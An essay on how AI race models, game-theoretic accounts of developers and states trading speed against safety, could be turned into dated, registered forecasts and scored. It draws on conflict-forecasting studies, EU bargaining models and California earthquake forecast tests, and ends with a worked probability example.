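# Registering and scoring forecasts from AI race models

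## AI race models and the case for testing them on future events

An AI race model is a formal, simulated or written account of how developers or states behave when each wants to be first to build very advanced AI. The players choose between speed and safety, or between competing and cooperating, and the modeler works out which choices follow from assumptions about what the players want and know. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have published such models since at least 2013. The models matter for policy because the prospects of a pause, a treaty or a liability rule differ a lot from one model to the next.

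No AI race has finished yet, so there are no past cases to check the models against. Researchers can, however, work out what each model predicts for the coming months or years, publish those forecasts with dates and probabilities, and later compare them with what happened.

### A choice between two developers

In the simplest version there are two developers, A and B. Each can work slowly and take safety precautions, or work faster without them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the payoffs as supporters of racing see them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.)

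| | B works safely | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A works safely | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. A does better by racing whether B works safely (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 3 by working safely. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual racing is its Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

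Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum print the table to argue against it. They doubt that the winner of a race would dominate the loser, and they argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophes that would also harm the winner. Small changes to the payoffs can change the game. Suppose racing against a rival who works safely is so dangerous that its payoff is 2.5 instead of 4. Working safely is then the best reply to a rival who works safely, and racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, so the outcome depends on what each player expects the other to do. Much of the disagreement between race models is about which payoffs belong in these four cells and what the players can see of each other before they choose.

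### The main families of race model

A model family is a group of race models that share a core mechanism but differ in their parameters and details. The boundaries are rough, and some papers fit partly in two families.

In the oldest family of formal models, teams can win the race by cutting safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives each of *n* teams a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first, and its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. The enmity *e* measures how bad a team considers a rival's success compared with a disaster; at *e* = 1, it considers them equally bad. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ/(*en*), capped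 at 1. With µ and *e* both equal to 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, and the risk for two teams rises to about 67 percent. If the model is right, teams should take fewer precautions as they become more hostile, more closely matched and, in most cases, more numerous. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends this model by letting firms pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes. The pledge has the same kind of effect as lower enmity, so safety rises.

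In evolutionary models, developers imitate whichever strategy earns more instead of calculating their best move. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a race in which safe developers give up some of their payoff and move at speed 1, while unsafe ones move at a higher speed *v* and risk losing everything. If the prize is close, the group does better with safe work once that risk exceeds 1 − 1/*v*, but imitation favours safe work only above 1 − 1/(3*v*). For *v* = 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent, and between them developers drift into unsafe work that leaves them all worse off. If the prize is far away, the returns on each intermediate product matter more, and in the paper's main example safe strategies take over. If the model is right, corner-cutting should spread as developers come to believe that the prize is near. *Artificial Intelligence Development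 Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) runs the same game on networks in which a few developers have far more connections than the rest, and finds much less unsafe behaviour under almost all settings.

Preemption models concentrate on the moment of deployment. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers two players who can each deploy an AGI of value *V* at a cost *I*. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

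- Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a player compares leading with following. A player deploys as soon as *V* exceeds *I*/π, however large *D* is. For deployment to be worth its own risk, *V* would have to exceed (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. For example, with π = 0.5, *I* = 1 and *D* = 10, players deploy once *V* exceeds 2, but they break even only at *V* = 12. Tan calls this gap the "suicide region" and concludes that a "warning shot", a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not by itself slow the race. It might even speed it up, if each player thinks its own precautions are better than its rival's. The result depends on comparing leading with following, which leaves out the case where both hold back. Tan's defence is that the race is already under way, so a rival's acceleration is the default.

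Two papers from 2026 again treat joint restraint as a possible outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing and racing. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. The harm from that loss, *C*, may be greater than the value of winning, which is set at 1. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, pausing is the best reply to a rival who pauses if *C* is above about 1.6, and the best reply even to a rival who races if *C* is above about 8.9. Between these thresholds the outcome depends on trust, and below about 1.6 both states race. When one state is well ahead, there is also a range of *C* in which the leader pauses and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues expect a moratorium to become more likely as governments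 come to fear loss of control.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster is possible whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety. Racing is the only equilibrium when the danger is low, and "pacing", in which equally capable firms advance no faster than safety does, is the only one when the danger is high. In between, both are equilibria, and the model does not determine which one the firms will play. Pacing depends on each firm being able to see the other break away and respond. A long lag between building a capability and releasing it makes breaking away more tempting, so we would expect restraint where firms disclose what they have built internally.

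Fudenberg and Koh mention two deterrence accounts, by Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025 and by the AI Futures Project in 2026, in which the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres could sustain cooperation between the United States and China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that similar logic could lead to conflict instead, because a state that expects AGI to give its adversary complete superiority has a reason to start a preventive war. Testing these accounts would mean watching for surveillance of data centres, explicit threats and sabotage.

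Finally, there are written scenarios such as *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, which describes a race between the United States and China without recommending one. A scenario has no equations, but it gives dates for events, which makes it easier to grade than most mathematical models. When an event doesn't occur, though, it can be hard to tell which assumption was wrong.

These families agree on a good deal. For example, Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams usually mean more danger, and Roussel and colleagues expect additional states to leave less room for a moratorium. They differ more over how players would respond to a serious accident. If it made catastrophe look worse or more likely, players would become more cautious in the models of Roussel, of Fudenberg and Koh, and of Han, but would carry on in Tan's. The families also differ on information. In the model of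 Armstrong and colleagues, disaster is least likely when nobody knows anyone's capability, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms need to observe each other to hold back, although the two papers use "information" in slightly different senses.

### Why a fit to known events is weak evidence

Tan cites recent history in support of a model in which alarm cannot slow the race, while Roussel and colleagues cite the same period in support of one in which alarm may end it. Tan finds the model consistent with 2024 and 2025, when the American and Chinese efforts accelerated while experts were sounding the alarm, and notes that in May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its "Superalignment" team, which worked on the safety of future AGI. Roussel and colleagues point out that by the Seoul summit that same month, eleven countries and the European Union had agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes, and that a 2023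 open letter calling for a six-month pause drew over 30,000 signatures. They take these as signs that the perceived cost of losing control is rising.

Neither the model of Roussel and colleagues nor Tan's model could be refuted by whether states slow down or keep racing, because each fits both outcomes. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, states pause once the cost that governments perceive crosses a threshold. Nobody measures this cost directly, so one can always infer that it is below the threshold if states keep racing and above it if they pause. Tan allows that a warning shot could work if it led governments to change the payoffs, for instance by imposing liability, so Tan's model fits both a slowdown after an accident and the absence of one.

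Gan (2026) reports this adjustment openly in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of catastrophe. One parameter, the contest sensitivity, governs how much an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning. Gan sets it at whatever value makes racing labs devote 50 percent of their computing power to capability research, because that is the speed the paper assumes. The 18 months that the racing labs take to get through the critical period is therefore an input. The model adds a comparison with a common rule on research, under which the same period would last 69 months. However, no value of the parameter gives the assumed speed if the critical period is shorter than about 13 months.

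Gan's paper also makes a claim that future events can test. On September 29, 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from going faster as it did before. Gan did not choose the parameters to match the labs' conduct under the accord, since most of that conduct has not happened yet. If the signatories cut their research effort sharply with no other apparent cause, and outsiders could measure the cut, that would be evidence against the model.

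### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science distinguish accommodation from prediction. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) defines a hypothesis as accommodating data if someone designed it to fit them, and as predicting data if it fits them without such design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the debate over whether prediction deserves more credit to the nineteenth century. William Whewell thought that a theory could not correctly predict a surprising result by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar", and John Maynard Keynes later called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary".

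A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows what Whewell had in mind. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and guesses the hundredth. Another predicts all 99 correctly before the tosses, then makes the same guess about the hundredth. Both have endorsed the same sequence on the same evidence, yet most people would trust the second person far more, because 99 correct predictions suggest a reliable method. John Worrall's account applies more closely to the problem with race models. He argues that when a theorist uses data to set a free parameter, the data support the finished theory only if there is independent reason to believe its core. Known events can thus indicate what value of *C* the model of Roussel and colleagues would need, but they give little reason to think that states weigh that cost in the way the model assumes.

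The best reply to this argument is that the timing of evidence doesn't matter in itself. Einstein gets credit for explaining the slow shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had measured well before general relativity, because it seemingly played no part in how he developed the theory. In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober argue that the real danger is overfitting, which means matching a theory so closely to noisy data that it fits the noise too. They suggest that accommodation, or building a theory to fit known data, is defective only when it lacks a safeguard against overfitting. A modeller who used few parameters and set aside part of the record could then run a fair test on past events.

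The reply seems right in principle, but it is of limited help to race models, because the relevant events are few and modellers have followed nearly all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theorist who already knows a result may tailor a theory to it without being aware of doing so. Nobody can tailor a model to an event that has not yet happened. But future events bring a different problem. Dellsén argues that accommodated data have one advantage, which is that they existed before the hypothesis, so nobody can have doctored them to support it. Future outcomes lack this protection, and a forecaster with a published prediction has a motive to read an unclear outcome generously. The rules for judging an outcome therefore need to be set before it occurs.

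### From a model to a registered forecast

Registration means publishing a timestamped probability that a defined event will happen by a set date, before anyone knows the outcome, and leaving it unchanged afterwards. Resolution is the later decision on whether the event happened, based on written criteria that name the sources that count. The claim "Labs will cut corners on safety" is too vague to resolve, because readers could reasonably disagree about whether it came true. A claim specific enough to resolve is "At least one of these five developers will remove a commitment from its published safety policy by June 30, 2027, according to the policies on their websites."

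A forecast also needs a baseline for comparison, and the obvious candidate is the base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. If developers had weakened such policies in three of the last twelve quarters, anyone could forecast a 25 percent chance for the next quarter without a theory of racing. A race model's forecasts are evidence for the model only if they are more accurate than the base rate.

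Families of models are harder to score because their members can produce different forecasts for the same question. The evolutionary game predicts a lot of unsafe work when all developers are equally connected and much less when a few are dominant. A wrong forecast might therefore be evidence against the assumption about connections but not against the core mechanism.

A single event is also weak evidence. Suppose that, after a serious accident, a preemption model gives a 10 percent probability that two leading developers announce a pause within six months, and a restraint model gives 40 percent. If no pause follows, the preemption model gave that outcome 90 percent and the restraint model gave it 60 percent, so the result favors the preemption model by only 1.5 to 1. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have run a registered contest of this kind between AI race models. It is unclear whether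 enough dated forecasts could resolve to distinguish the families of models while the answer is still useful.

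## What earlier tests of competing models found

The closest precedents for a contest between race models come from three fields. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, asked game theorists to predict how real conflicts had ended, without telling them the outcomes. Political scientists tested rival bargaining models on past European Union decisions. Seismologists in California collected competing earthquake forecasts and waited five years to see which did best. Only the seismologists tested forecasts made before the events.

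### Game theorists and disguised conflicts

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, asked whether game theory helps predict what the parties to a conflict will decide. Green found no direct evidence in a literature search or by emailing 474 addresses of game theorists, and therefore assembled descriptions of six real conflicts, including a nurses' strike, a pay dispute between American football players and team owners, and an investment decision at British Steel. Most of the descriptions disguised the parties. Each description came with three to six possible decisions, and participants picked the one they thought the parties had made.

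Three groups made forecasts from the same material. The first, mostly students, read a description of the conflict and used their unaided judgement. The second consisted of game theorists, who knew that Green was testing game theory. The third, also mostly students, acted out the conflict. Each person took a role, such as union negotiator or hospital manager, and the players improvised together, often for about an hour. The decision they reached counted as their forecast.

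Green wrote to 558 game theorists, and 21 of them supplied 99 usable forecasts. Averaged across the six conflicts, their forecasts were right 37 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for unaided judgement and 64 percent for role-play. Random picks would have been right 27 percent of the time.

The game theorists forecast better than the students on average only because of the Panalba case, in which a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products. In that case, 84 percent of the game theorists' forecasts were right. It was also the only case in which they beat the role-players, who all played board members and so had no opponent to bargain with. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, J. Scott Armstrong (2002), who is not the Armstrong who modelled AI races, recalculated the averages without this case. Game theorists then scored 28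 percent, about the same as students and chance, and role-players scored 61 percent.

Several commentators suspected that Green had picked conflicts that do not suit game theory. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) responded by looking up the kinds of conflict to which game theorists had applied their methods, such as contests over a shared resource and responses to a new competitor. Green then added three cases of these kinds and dropped Panalba. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for all eight conflicts, with role-play now called simulated interaction.

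| Conflict | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Simulated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists seek state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover (new) | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| British Steel investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade (new) | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
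| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates (new) | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists did better on the new conflicts (39 percent) than on the old ones (26 percent), but overall they only matched the students. Simulated interaction beat the game theorists in all eight cases, which would happen about once in 256 times if the two methods were equally good. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green and Armstrong compared 106 forecasts by other experts with 169 by novices and found that neither group did much better than guessing. Experts did better when they reasoned systematically from similar past conflicts, and forecasts made this way were right 45 percent of the time in Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts* (2003).

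Some reviewers also objected that 21 game theorists were too few, or that the procedures varied too much between groups. Armstrong answered that a panel of five to 20 experts is usually enough, and that most of the biases favoured game theory. For example, the game theorists had volunteered and knew that Green would publish their names. But Armstrong was not a neutral referee, because much of the student and role-play data came from Armstrong's earlier studies, and Armstrong had promised Green, with the editor's permission, that the journal would accept the paper if Green dealt reasonably with the reviewers' concerns. Bolton argued that designing a good role-play already takes knowledge of game theory, according to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog post about a commentary by George Wright. If Bolton is right, the role-players'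 success was partly due to game theory.

Green (2002) replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* that none of these concerns threatened the main conclusion, and invited advocates of game theory to replicate the work. Green also suggested that if game theory cannot forecast, its other uses may be ill founded. This bears on the common defence that models exist to give insight.

Green concedes the objection that matters most for race models, which is that nothing indicates that any of the game theorists built a formal model. In the first study, they spent about 40 minutes on each conflict. Five economics students rated their explanations from 0 to 10 for signs of applied game theory, and the average was 2.2. Forecasts whose explanations showed more knowledge of game theory were right 48 percent of the time, against 33 percent for the rest, but the gap could easily be due to chance. The studies therefore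 tested the judgement of people who know game theory. Their results are a reason to distrust a race modeller's hunches, but much weaker evidence about forecasts calculated from a race model.

The game theorists were also not predicting the future. For six of the eight conflicts in the later study, the researchers listed the options after the conflict was over. An author who knows the outcome may emphasise the facts that point towards it, even when trying to be fair. Green recommended further research on unresolved conflicts.

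It was sometimes hard to decide which forecasts were right, even when the outcomes were known. In the supermarket case, one option was "either A or B". Green first counted it as correct and later as half correct, which lowered the game theorists' score on that conflict from 31 to 23 percent. Green also asked five people to rate how well each option matched what had happened. For three of the eight conflicts, no option got full marks from a majority of the raters. A registered contest would need written rules for scoring such cases.

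Counting picks as right or wrong also loses information. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties in which unaided judgement put the chance of a cancelled contract at 12 percent and role-play put it at 42 percent, and the parties did cancel. Both methods had rated an agreement as more likely, so both would count as wrong, even though role-play gave much better warning of the cancellation.

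### Bargaining models and European Union decisions

Studies of EU lawmaking more closely resemble a contest between race models because researchers run several formal models on the same data. For each disputed issue, they place the possible outcomes on a scale and record where each government and EU institution stood. They also estimate how much each one cared about the issue, which they call salience. Each model uses these inputs to predict a point on the scale, which the researchers compare with the decision lawmakers adopted. Since the models use the same data, differences in accuracy come mostly from their assumptions about bargaining.

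Schneider, Finke and Bailer (2010), in *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, compared models of this kind on 66 legislative decisions, using data from interviews with experts. They started from the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get if talks failed. Suppose two players divide 100 euros and get nothing if they disagree. If one receives *x*, the product is *x*(100 − *x*), which is largest at an even split. The model can give a player with more resources extra weight by raising that player's gain to a higher power. With *x*²(100 − *x*), the stronger player gets about 67 euros.

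Schneider and colleagues tested three ways in which a player might gain an advantage. A government might have more resources, it might care more about the issue (salience), or it might face constraints at home that make its refusals credible. The model with salience was the most accurate. Constraints at home mattered little, which counts against Thomas Schelling's well-known conjecture that such constraints can help negotiators. Models based on resources were less accurate on average but made relatively precise point predictions. Which model looks best can therefore depend on whether forecasts are scored by average error or by exact hits.

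Franchino and Mariotto (2021), in *Bargaining outcomes and success in EU economic governance reforms*, studied 35 disputed issues in the reforms of the EU's budget and economic rules between 1997 and 2013. They set the status quo at 0 and the most reformist position at 100. They took governments' positions when negotiations began from Council documents and other records. They normally set salience at 1, but raised it to 1.25 when a government had made a special effort to put its view on record.

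Their compromise model predicts an average of everyone's positions, weighted by power and salience. If player *i* has position *x*ᵢ, power *v*ᵢ and salience *s*ᵢ, the predicted outcome is

Σ *v*ᵢ*s*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ *v*ᵢ*s*ᵢ.

If three equally powerful governments hold positions at 0, 50 and 100 and care equally about the issue, the prediction is 50. If the reformist government at 100 has a salience of 1.25 and the other two have 1, the prediction rises to about 54. The formula does not include who drafts the law, who can veto it or what happens if talks fail.

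Procedural models include all of these. They identify which proposals would pass under the voting rules, given that a government will block anything it likes less than the status quo. They then predict that the European Commission, which drafts the law, will get the one it likes best. Despite the extra detail, such models have usually been less accurate than bargaining models. Franchino and Mariotto again found the compromise model accurate and robust. But a procedural model also did well once they assumed that failure to agree would be very bad for governments, so that governments could not credibly hold out for the status quo. The two suggest that earlier procedural models did poorly because researchers had misjudged how bad failure would be.

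Race models face the same difficulty with the perceived cost of losing control, on which the model of Roussel and colleagues depends. Franchino and Mariotto could argue for a high cost of failure because they knew several of these negotiations took place under the threat of a eurozone break-up. A modeller who wants credit for a forecast has to commit to a figure for the cost of losing control in advance. Franchino and Mariotto also found that the procedural model was more sensitive to measurement error, so a model with more institutional detail may need better data before that detail improves its forecasts.

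One issue in their data shows how much the coding depends on judgement. In 1997, governments argued over which recessions would excuse a country from the deficit rules. Germany and the Netherlands wanted automatic exemptions only if the economy had shrunk by at least 2 percent in a year, while Belgium, France and Italy wanted to leave the decision to the Council, where the governments vote. The regulation included the 2 percent threshold but also let the Council excuse milder recessions, so Franchino and Mariotto placed the outcome at 50. A coder who considered only the threshold would have placed it near 100, the German and Dutch position, and the models would have received different scores.

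The simple model is not always the most accurate. In *Crisis Bargaining in the European Union*, Finke and Bailer applied three bargaining models to the reforms of the eurozone crisis and found that market pressure weakened debtor countries. On the measures their study shares with Franchino and Mariotto's, a procedural model that accounted for the status quo was the most accurate. A ranking of models based on routine legislation may not hold in a crisis, and the events that most interest AI race modellers would probably be crises.

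Neither EU comparison involved forecasts made in advance. The researchers knew the outcomes when they ran the models, and in the 2021 study they also placed the positions and outcomes on the scale themselves. Recording positions at the start of a negotiation offers some protection against hindsight, because lawmakers have not yet settled the result.

A long record of published forecasts from a bargaining model would be stronger evidence. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita is the best-known person to claim such a record. Bueno de Mesquita (2011), in *Fox-Hedging or Knowing*, quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow, who wrote that Bueno de Mesquita's work on policy decisions had "demonstrated the power of using game theory". Arrow's opinion deserves some weight, but it cannot replace a complete list of forecasts, including failures, with their dates and outcomes. In the same online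 debate, Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock proposed testing forecasting methods more directly by having them compete in a tournament, as Cato Unbound's *IARPA and Open Testing Methods* (2011) summarises.

### Earthquake forecasts in California

Seismologists have run such a tournament. A working group called Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models (RELM) invited research teams to turn their theories about earthquakes into forecasts for California for the five years from 2006 through 2010. Schorlemmer, Zechar and colleagues (2010) describe it in *First Results of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment* as "a truly prospective earthquake prediction effort". The group also outlined how it would evaluate the forecasts and planned a testing centre so that the teams would not have to grade their own work.

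All the teams used the same format, so teams with very different theories had to answer the same questions. The organisers divided the region into 7,682 cells, each a tenth of a degree, or roughly 10 kilometres, on a side (Sachs, Lee and colleagues, 2012, *Implications of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models test of earthquake forecasts*). For each cell, a team stated how many earthquakes it expected in every magnitude band above 4.95. Green's game theorists had more freedom, and nine of the 21 skipped at least one of the first five conflicts, which makes their average harder to interpret.

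Thirty-one earthquakes large enough to count occurred in the five years. According to *Final Evaluation of the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models Experiment*, a project summary from the Southern California Earthquake Center, evaluators checked 17 forecasts against the number, sizes and locations of these earthquakes and compared the forecasts with one another. The winning forecast used a simple method. It smoothed the locations of earthquakes of magnitude 2 and above since 1981 into a map and predicted that larger ones would occur in the same places. Forecasts based on GPS measurements showed some skill, but a simulator based on earthquake physics did poorly.

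The winning forecast is essentially a detailed base rate. It does not represent why earthquakes happen, yet it beat a model that tried to. This shows that a plausible mechanism may add nothing to a forecast, and AI race models could easily have the same problem. The losing model's physics may still be right, because a simulator can have the right mechanism but poor estimates of its inputs.

Sachs and colleagues scored eleven of the forecasts differently. Some teams had predicted too many earthquakes and others too few, so the researchers separated where each team expected earthquakes from how many it expected. Within each magnitude band, they divided a team's expected number for each cell by its total for all cells. The resulting shares add up to 1, so a team could raise one cell's share only by lowering others. A forecast with no skill gives every cell 1/7,682, or about 0.00013. A team that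 gave a cell 0.01 rated it 77 times as likely as it was under the no-skill forecast.

This is an informative score, but Sachs and colleagues introduced it after the test had ended. They counted how often each forecast had given the highest share to a cell where an earthquake struck, and they also averaged the shares it had given to such cells. A bold forecast can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. An analyst who favours one forecast could choose the measure that suits it once the results are in, so a contest needs to name its main score before it begins.

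The follow-up to RELM is the best available evidence on whether success with past data carries over to the future. After the first test, researchers combined the winning map with other models, and some of these hybrids clearly outperformed it on past earthquakes. *Prospective evaluation of multiplicative hybrid earthquake forecasting models in California* (Bayona, Savran and colleagues, 2022) then tested 16 hybrids and six of the original forecasts on the 40 earthquakes recorded from 2011 to 2020. None was significantly more informative than the old winner. Bayona and colleagues concluded that the fit behind the hybrids was not stable over time. Hitchcock and Sober call this danger overfitting, and it appeared in a field with far more data than the study of AI races has.

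Clusters were also a problem. The ten years included a swarm of earthquakes near Hawthorne, Nevada, in 2016 and the Ridgecrest sequence in California in 2019. The standard test treats the earthquakes in a sequence as independent events, so a model that missed a cluster was penalized for each earthquake in it. Bayona and colleagues therefore added a test based only on whether each cell had any earthquakes. This greatly reduced the effect of clusters, although most models still failed to describe the spatial pattern adequately. Because they ran more than one test on each model, they also reported results at a stricter threshold for failure, 0.025 instead of 0.05.

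Later work suggests that tests can identify better models if they include enough events. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* covers 27 models that ran automatically between August 2007 and August 2018. They issued more than 50,000 next-day forecasts, which the researchers compared with 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more. About a quarter of the models were consistent with the number of earthquakes, two-thirds with the locations and 95 percent with the magnitudes. Newer models and those calibrated on smaller earthquakes did best. Because the project used daily forecasts and counted smaller earthquakes, it collected many more outcomes than RELM had and could detect progress that a short list of large earthquakes might have missed.

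### Applying the lessons to race models

A contest between race models could borrow most of RELM's design. The organisers would publish one list of questions and require a probability for every question from each model family, including questions that the family's theory barely covers. A base-rate forecast would be entered under the same rules. Someone other than the modellers would write the questions and judge the outcomes.

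The EU studies suggest registering the inputs along with the forecasts. Two race models may disagree about whether a state will pause because they treat bargaining between states differently, or because they use different estimates of how much governments fear losing control. Using the same estimates in both models would help show how much of the disagreement comes from their treatment of bargaining. Modellers who reject the shared estimates could enter a second forecast with their own, and the difference between the two scores would show how much their inputs had affected their score.

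The earthquake results are also a reason to ask about small, frequent events. A treaty or a joint pause may not happen for years, while developers revise safety policies and bring forward releases much more often. Seismologists have good evidence that small earthquakes show where larger ones will strike, but nobody has shown that minor changes in a developer's conduct indicate how it would act in a crisis. Accurate forecasts of small events would therefore justify only limited trust in a model's forecasts of large ones.

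Some of RELM's advantages will be hard to reproduce for AI race models. Instruments record earthquakes, whereas evidence about an AI race can depend on developers' press releases. Forecasts also do not affect earthquakes, but they could affect what AI developers do. If a widely read forecast gave a 70 percent chance that a named developer would drop a safety commitment, the developer might keep the commitment to avoid embarrassment, or drop it sooner because its rivals now expected it to.

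## Deriving dated probabilities from a race model

Every team in the RELM experiment had to state how many earthquakes it expected in each cell, which made the forecasts comparable. Race models usually predict only the direction of an effect, such as that safety falls when more rivals join, without a date or a probability. Anyone who wants to test the model has to supply both, and their choices can affect the forecast as much as the theory does.

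The model of Armstrong and colleagues does not include time, because each team picks a safety level once and then somebody wins. Even models that include time can be hard to convert to dates. Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed from moment to moment, but they don't tie their unit of time to a month or a year. Gan counts in months, but the count starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, so turning the 18 months of Gan's race into a calendar forecast requires an estimate of when that will happen.

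### The steps of the conversion

The modeller begins by naming the players and the period, replacing "four developers" with four particular companies and "soon" with dates such as January 1 to December 31, 2027. A model that doesn't represent time predicts a change in behaviour only when one of its parameters changes, so the modeller also needs to identify a parameter that could change during the period. A new rival might join, hostility might grow, or the leader's advantage might shrink. Policies can also be modelled as parameter changes. In the model of Bova and colleagues, if firms pledge half of any windfall to causes whose success they regard as 40 percent as bad as a disaster, they behave as if enmity were 62.5 percent of its former value.

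The next step is to set the parameters. Many of them have no natural unit, and no company publishes how bad it would consider a rival's victory compared with a catastrophe. Forecasters should therefore give each parameter a range, perhaps from a survey of experts, and publish it with the forecast. Gan's paper has a useful table that labels every input as assumed, fitted to a target or taken from a scenario. It also repeats the main results for critical periods of 9 to 36 months.

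A computer can then draw values from the ranges thousands of times and solve the model for each draw. Some models have more than one solution. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms may either race or pace themselves when danger is in the middle range. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), players each decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology, and having no restrictions is always an equilibrium, even when safer ones exist. Polborn cites the economist Jack Hirshleifer's argument that players in such games will settle on the best equilibrium. A pessimist might instead assign half of the draws to the worst one. Either choice is defensible, but the modeller has to make it before the outcome is known.

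Each draw produces a quantity inside the model, such as a safety level of 0.4, which nobody can observe. A linking assumption is a stated rule that connects this quantity to an observable event. For example, the rule might be that a developer weakens its safety framework when its safety level falls by 0.1. (A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will then apply.) The forecast probability is the share of draws in which the event happens. Repeating the calculation under a second plausible rule shows how much the forecast depends on the rule rather than on the theory. Publishing the rule early also helps, because otherwise a modeller can blame it for any wrong forecast.

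### A worked example

Suppose the question is whether a company, developer A, will weaken its safety framework during 2027, for instance by removing a commitment. We use the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in the version where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of the *n* teams can lower its safety level *s* to improve its odds of winning. The winner's *s* is also its chance of avoiding disaster. The highest possible capability is µ, and *e* is the enmity between teams.

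The equilibrium comes from weighing a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the gain is ε*se*/µ. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs ε/*n*. The two are equal when

*s* = µ/(*en*),

with a maximum of 1. The other inputs below are illustrative. They are invented to show the arithmetic and are not estimates of anything.

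- Four developers are racing at the start of 2027, and there is a 30 percent chance that a fifth joins by June 30.
- µ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 2, and *e* anywhere between 0.5 and 1, independently of each other.
- If the equilibrium safety level falls by at least 0.1, developer A has a 50 percent chance of weakening its framework by December 31. The chance is not 100 percent because a company can also cut safety in ways that leave its published policy intact, such as running shorter tests.
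- Whatever its rivals do, there is a separate 10 percent chance that A weakens its framework for reasons outside the model, such as new management.

When the fifth developer joins, the safety level falls from µ/(4*e*) to µ/(5*e*), a drop of µ/(20*e*). Three possible draws look like this:

| µ | *e* | Safety with four developers | Safety with five | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
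| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

Only the last draw reaches the threshold of 0.1. In this case a simulation isn't necessary, because the fall reaches 0.1 whenever µ is at least 2*e*, and that is true of exactly one third of the possible draws. The rest is arithmetic:

- If a fifth developer joins, the chance that the race makes A weaken its framework is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6.
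- Including the outside reasons, A's chance of weakening its framework is then 1 − (5/6 × 0.9), or 25 percent.
- If nobody joins, only the outside reasons remain, and the chance is 10 percent.
- The overall forecast is 0.3 × 25 + 0.7 × 10, or 14.5 percent.

The race itself contributes just 4.5 of those 14.5 percentage points.

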